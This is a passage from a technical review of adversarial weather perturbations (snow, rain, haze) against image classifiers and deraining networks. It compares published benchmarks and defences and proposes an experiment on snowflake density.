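Kang and colleagues also tested a model trained on snow at ε = 8 against the other attacks in their benchmark, alongside models trained on seven other distortions. They conclude that a defence built for one attack doesn't necessarily protect against others.

The benchmark's average score is a poor measure of how well snow training protects against other attacks, because Snow is one of the six attacks it averages. A model that scored 100 against Snow and 0 against the other five would average 16.7, more than the 14.0 of a normally trained network. A fair score for a snow-trained model has to leave out Snow, and probably Gabor too, since the two attacks draw their particles in similar ways.

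Training methods that aim at general robustness are a possible alternative, and Kaufmann and colleagues tested two of them on ImageNet-100 in 2023. Perceptual adversarial training replaces the Lp limit with an estimate of how different two pictures look to people, taken from the inner layers of a classifier. It averaged 26.2% over the eight benchmark attacks, compared with 25.0% for the best model trained on pixel changes (the main text gives 22.6% for that baseline). Adding a penalty on how much the network's high-level features vary under attack raised the score to 29.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%. The penalty is similar to the one Dai and colleagues use, and the higher score is some evidence that such penalties help against attacks the model never saw.

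### An experiment on density alone

Testing whether training at one particle density protects at others would need only modest resources. Researchers could start with the code and models that Kang and colleagues published and add a setting for the number of flakes.

The main experiment would train ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100 with 50, 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 flakes per picture, then test each network at all five densities. Flakes of 3 by 3 pixels would cover between 0.9% and 18% of the picture at these densities. Each flake should have the same brightness cap at every density, so that only the number of flakes changes. Repeating the tests with the same L2 limit at every density instead would show how much the results depend on the choice of budget.

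Each density needs several training runs because results can vary widely with the random seed. When Kang and colleagues trained the same network twice on L∞ and Elastic attacks together, its accuracy on new images was 35% against L∞ and 74% against Elastic with one seed, and 47% and 44% with another. Joint training was unusually unstable, but differences of that size would hide most effects of density. Three seeds for each of the five densities make 15 models, and a mixed model trained on all densities would add another three, for a total of 18, compared with 48 in the original benchmark.

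The comparison also needs an undefended network at every density, since light snow may do little damage to any model. Testing random snow at the same densities would show how much of the remaining damage comes from optimising the flakes. Human raters should check the pictures with 1,000 flakes, because some objects may no longer be recognisable.

The test attack has to be stronger than the one in training, with at least 200 steps and several restarts with new flake positions. To avoid the most likely artefact, the tester also starts a 500-flake attack from the result of the 250-flake attack, adding 250 flakes of zero brightness at random places and keeping the most damaging picture found so far. The attack with 500 flakes then can't do worse than the attack with 250, so the measured accuracies will be consistent with the nesting argument.

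Let Acc(m, n) be the accuracy of a model trained at m flakes and tested at n, with m = 0 for the undefended network. The share of protection that carries over is

C(m, n) = [ Acc(m, n) − Acc(0, n) ] / [ Acc(n, n) − Acc(0, n) ]

Suppose that, when tested at 1,000 flakes, the undefended network scores 2%, a model trained at 1,000 flakes scores 50%, and one trained at 250 scores 30%. Then C(250, 1000) is 28/48, or 58%. Values near 100% for n > m would mean that training teaches a network to ignore flakes almost regardless of their number. Values near zero would mean that it only learns to resist the number it was trained on. For n < m, the tester should also check clean accuracy, because the L∞ results suggest that most of the loss there would come from the model being a worse classifier in general.

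## Does removing the rain before classification help?

A deraining network can estimate the dry version of a rainy photograph before classification, so the classifier itself doesn't have to change. Zhai and colleagues proposed this as the defence against their own streak attack. In their test, it recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that Inception v3 had lost to rain. But the test used random rain, and no attacker was trying to get past the deraining network.

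### Training on mixed layers of optimised rain

Deraining networks learn from pairs of pictures, one dry and one with artificial rain. Zhai and colleagues alter the rainy picture in each pair:

1. Run the streak attack k times on the dry photograph, each time from a new random set of drops, to get rain layers R₁, …, R_k.
2. Draw random positive weights w₁, …, w_k that add up to 1.
3. Combine the layers into R = w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k.
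4. Pick either the dry photograph or its rainy partner at random, and add R to it.

The network is then trained to recover the dry photograph. The mixing is meant to add variety, and the attack is meant to produce rain that is hard for classifiers to handle.

Because the weights add up to 1, the mixture has more streaks than a single attack, but fainter ones. With three layers at the default density, it has up to 1,341 drops instead of 447, at a third of the usual brightness on average. If all weightings are equally likely, one layer gets more than 90% of the weight only about 3% of the time. The network would then rarely see a single attack layer at full strength. (Zhai and colleagues don't report the value of k.)

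The attack tunes the streaks to fool the classifier, not the deraining network, so the deraining network may still remove them easily.

### How much cleaner the pictures get

The usual score for deraining is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( MAX² / MSE )

MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference between the derained picture and the true dry one. A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is better, and an extra 3 decibels halves the squared error. Zhai and colleagues trained two deraining networks, PreNet and EfDeRain, and tested them on two collections of artificial rain.

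| PSNR after training on | PreNet, Rain100H | PreNet, Rain1400 | EfDeRain, Rain100H | EfDeRain, Rain1400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rainy pictures | 29.44 | 32.56 | 30.35 | 32.06 |
| Added mixtures of ordinary rain | 30.10 | 32.29 | 30.62 | 32.49 |
| Added mixtures of optimised rain | 30.65 | 32.95 | 31.04 | 32.72 |

On Rain100H, a set with heavy rain, PreNet improved from 29.44 to 30.65 decibels, which reduces the typical pixel error from about 8.6 to 7.5 brightness levels out of 255. Mixtures of ordinary rain account for 0.66 of the 1.21 decibels gained, so more than half of the gain comes from mixing rather than optimising. Zhai and colleagues call the benefit of ordinary mixtures marginal, which seems unfair given these numbers, but optimised rain did better than ordinary rain in all four comparisons, by 0.23 to 0.66 decibels.

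### How much accuracy comes back

To test classification, Zhai and colleagues added random rain to their 1,000 photographs, at the higher of the two densities they had used to compare random with optimised rain. They then cleaned the pictures and ran four classifiers on them.

| Accuracy | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry photographs | 95.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
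| Random rain | 54.5% | 56.8% | 58.4% | 56.0% |
| Cleaned by PreNet | 82.4% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Cleaned by PreNet trained with optimised rain | 85.6% | 87.4% | 88.5% | 87.2% |

Ordinary deraining restored 27.9 of the 41.4 points that Inception v3 had lost. Training the remover with optimised rain added another 3.2 points. EfDeRain gave almost the same results, and the extra gain was between 2.4 and 3.5 points across both removers and all four classifiers. So most of the benefit comes from ordinary deraining.

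The accuracy test leaves out the remover trained on mixtures of ordinary rain, so it can't show how much of those three points comes from the optimisation. It also omits dry photographs passed through the remover. A car's camera mostly records dry scenes, and a network trained to remove rain might erase some real detail from them.

The bigger gap is that Zhai and colleagues don't report how well deraining works against optimised rain, which cut Inception v3's accuracy on the photographs to 1.4%. Deraining might help quite a lot, because even an imperfect remover would disturb the close fit between the streaks and the network they were tuned on. But this only helps against an attacker who doesn't know about the remover.

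### An attacker who knows about the remover

Let g be the deraining network and f the classifier. An attacker who can see both will tune the rain settings δ to maximise

L( f( g( A(x, δ) ) ), y )

The rain remover is a neural network, so the attack can backpropagate through it as easily as through the classifier. If the remover cuts the brightness of every streak by 90%, the gradient shrinks to a tenth of its size, but this hardly matters because the streak attack uses only the gradient's sign.

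Good rain removers make the attacker's job harder, since whatever they remove completely can't affect the classifier. The attacker has to exploit the remover's mistakes instead. If a streak adds 0.24 to a pixel and the network subtracts 0.20, the remaining 0.04 is about 10 brightness levels, and the attacker can look for streaks that the network underestimates. Subtracting too much may help the attacker more. Added streaks can only brighten a photograph, but a remover that mistakes the white edge of a road sign for rain will darken or delete it. The defence would then allow changes that rain alone can't make.

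None of the studies described here tunes rain or snow against a removal model and a classifier together. The closest evidence comes from attacks that alter images in other ways.

### Pixel noise against deraining networks

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD to find faint noise that, when added to rainy pictures, pushes the output of six deraining networks as far as possible from their normal output. They limited the noise to an L∞ size of 1, 2, 4 or 8 out of 255 and averaged the results. One version of the attack measures the change in the output pixel by pixel, while the other uses LPIPS, a distance computed from the inner layers of an image network, which is closer to what a classifier responds to.

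| PSNR on Rain100H | No noise | Pixel version | LPIPS version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPRNet | 30.56 | 13.47 | 22.70 |
| JORDER-E | 29.75 | 10.91 | 16.22 |
| RCDNet | 29.65 | 12.29 | 18.54 |
| PreNet | 29.58 | 8.82 | 11.22 |
| RESCAN | 28.90 | 11.40 | 17.54 |
| UMRL | 26.05 | 12.94 | 21.44 |

The rainy pictures score 12.05 before deraining. Under the pixel version, three of the six networks therefore return a picture further from the clean original than the rainy one they received. PreNet, the network in the accuracy table above, does worst.

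A derained picture with a decent PSNR can still be unusable for the next network. On a set of rainy street scenes, the LPIPS version left all six deraining networks with a PSNR of about 19 to 20, against 11 to 13 for the pixel version. Yet a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with its type of object, did worse after the LPIPS version for five of the six. Yu and colleagues also designed an attack that changes the derained picture as much as possible for a machine while keeping its pixels close to normal. In their example, the cleaned street looks fine to a person, but the segmentation fails.

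Two of Yu and colleagues' other variants are closer to tuned rain. One restricts the noise to pixels that already have rain on them, and the other is optimised to make the remover leave the rain in place. They show examples of both working against MPRNet, the most robust of the six removers on Rain100H under either version of the attack. The noise can still take any value within its limit, so these examples don't show whether a rain generator could produce an equally damaging pattern.

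### One pattern of pixel shifts for every picture

Hu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Potential Auto-driving Threat*, attack a deraining network called RainCCN by moving pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. A generator network learns one pattern of shifts that works on all pictures, so the attacker doesn't have to compute a new one for each frame. On real rainy photographs, the pattern lowered RainCCN's PSNR from 27.13 to 19.96.

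Random shifts lowered the PSNR to 22.53, almost two thirds of the drop that the learned pattern caused. The effect on YOLOv5, an object detector, was similar. Its identification error rose from 0.05 to 0.09 with the learned pattern and to 0.08 with random shifts. PSNR is also a flawed measure here, because shifting the pixels distorts the photograph and PSNR compares the result with the undistorted original, so even a perfect deraining network would lose points. Hu, Li and colleagues don't give the score of shifted pictures without rain, which would show how much of the drop is unrelated to deraining. They tested one network and did not try the attack in the real world, as they acknowledge.

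### Hardening the remover

A defender can also train the rain remover against attacks. Yu and colleagues combined the most robust parts of several designs and added a penalty on how far noise can move the output. On Rain100H, their model reached a PSNR of 24.46 under the pixel version of the attack, compared with 13.47 for MPRNet. Without the penalty it reached 15.35, so most of the gain came from the penalty. Deraining became slightly worse when there was no attack, with structural similarity to the dry picture falling from 0.897 to 0.867. However, the training and test noise were of the same kind, and classifiers trained this way gained little protection against weather tuned on another network.

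In *PEARL*, Jiao, Chu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to remove rain and noise together before segmentation. Their score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over object classes, where 100 is perfect. On images with rain and noise of up to 8/255, ordinary deraining followed by segmentation scored 1.92, no better than the 2.42 for segmentation alone. Using the new model before segmentation raised the score to 41.69.

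That figure is hard to interpret as a worst case. In training, Jiao and colleagues compute the noise against the segmentation network alone, without the remover. In a separate test with rain but no noise, their system scored 31.96, compared with 37.52 for ordinary deraining. By the same nesting argument as for flake density, a true worst case can't score higher than rain alone. So either the two tests used different settings, or the noise wasn't the most damaging for the whole system. Different settings are quite likely, because the share of correctly labelled pixels moves the other way.

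### Snow, haze and opaque patches

Networks that remove snow are also vulnerable to pixel noise. Frants and Again (2025), in *Quaternion-Hadamard Network*, built a dataset of gradient attacks on networks that remove haze, rain streaks and snow. The attacks can leave the weather in place, add artefacts or badly alter the scene. As a defence, they propose another network that removes the noise before the image reaches the weather remover. This network includes a threshold with no usable gradient, which Frants and Again say prevents gradient-based attacks. But they replace the threshold with a smooth function during training, and an attacker who knows the design can do the same. This weakness justifies Kaufmann and colleagues' decision to exclude defences of this type from their benchmark.

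*Fine-Tuning Adversarially-Robust Transformers for Single-Image Dehazing* (2025) reports that changing a single pixel lowered the PSNR of undefended dehazing networks by 1 to 2.84 decibels, which means 26% to 92% more squared error. A few small flakes may therefore affect a snow remover's output beyond the area they cover.

Simple filters are another option, but *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports that optimised fog on aerial and satellite images survives JPEG compression and filtering better than other attacks. This is probably because such filters mostly remove fine detail, and fog is smooth.

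A more promising idea is to estimate the particles and the clean picture at the same time. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, assume that the defender knows the type of disturbance but not its settings. Starting from the attacked picture, their program searches for a clean image x and settings δ that minimise

(how unnatural x looks to a diffusion model) + λ₁ · (size of δ) + λ₂ · ‖x_adv − A(x, δ)‖²

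The diffusion model is an image generator trained on ordinary pictures. The last term requires that applying the estimated disturbance to x reproduce the attacked picture x_adv. A defender could use a snow renderer as A, with the number of flakes as one of the unknowns.

Nan and colleagues tested blur, distortion and square patches, but not snow or rain. On 32-pixel traffic signs, a 7-by-7 patch cut accuracy to 13.7% with no defence. Their method restored it to 74.2%, against 46.3% for a general-purpose diffusion cleaner. Accuracy with their method fell gradually as the patch grew, from 85.2% at 5-by-5 to 68.0% at 9-by-9. On ImageNet the advantage was much smaller, at 48.1% against 43.0%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 75.8% to 65.3%.

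Faint streaks should be easier to undo than patches, because the cleaning program has to fill in whatever a patch hides. Cleaning is slow, taking up to 500 steps per picture. Nan and colleagues call their attacks white-box, but the objective they give for the attacker includes only the classifier, so it isn't clear that the attack took the cleaning steps into account.
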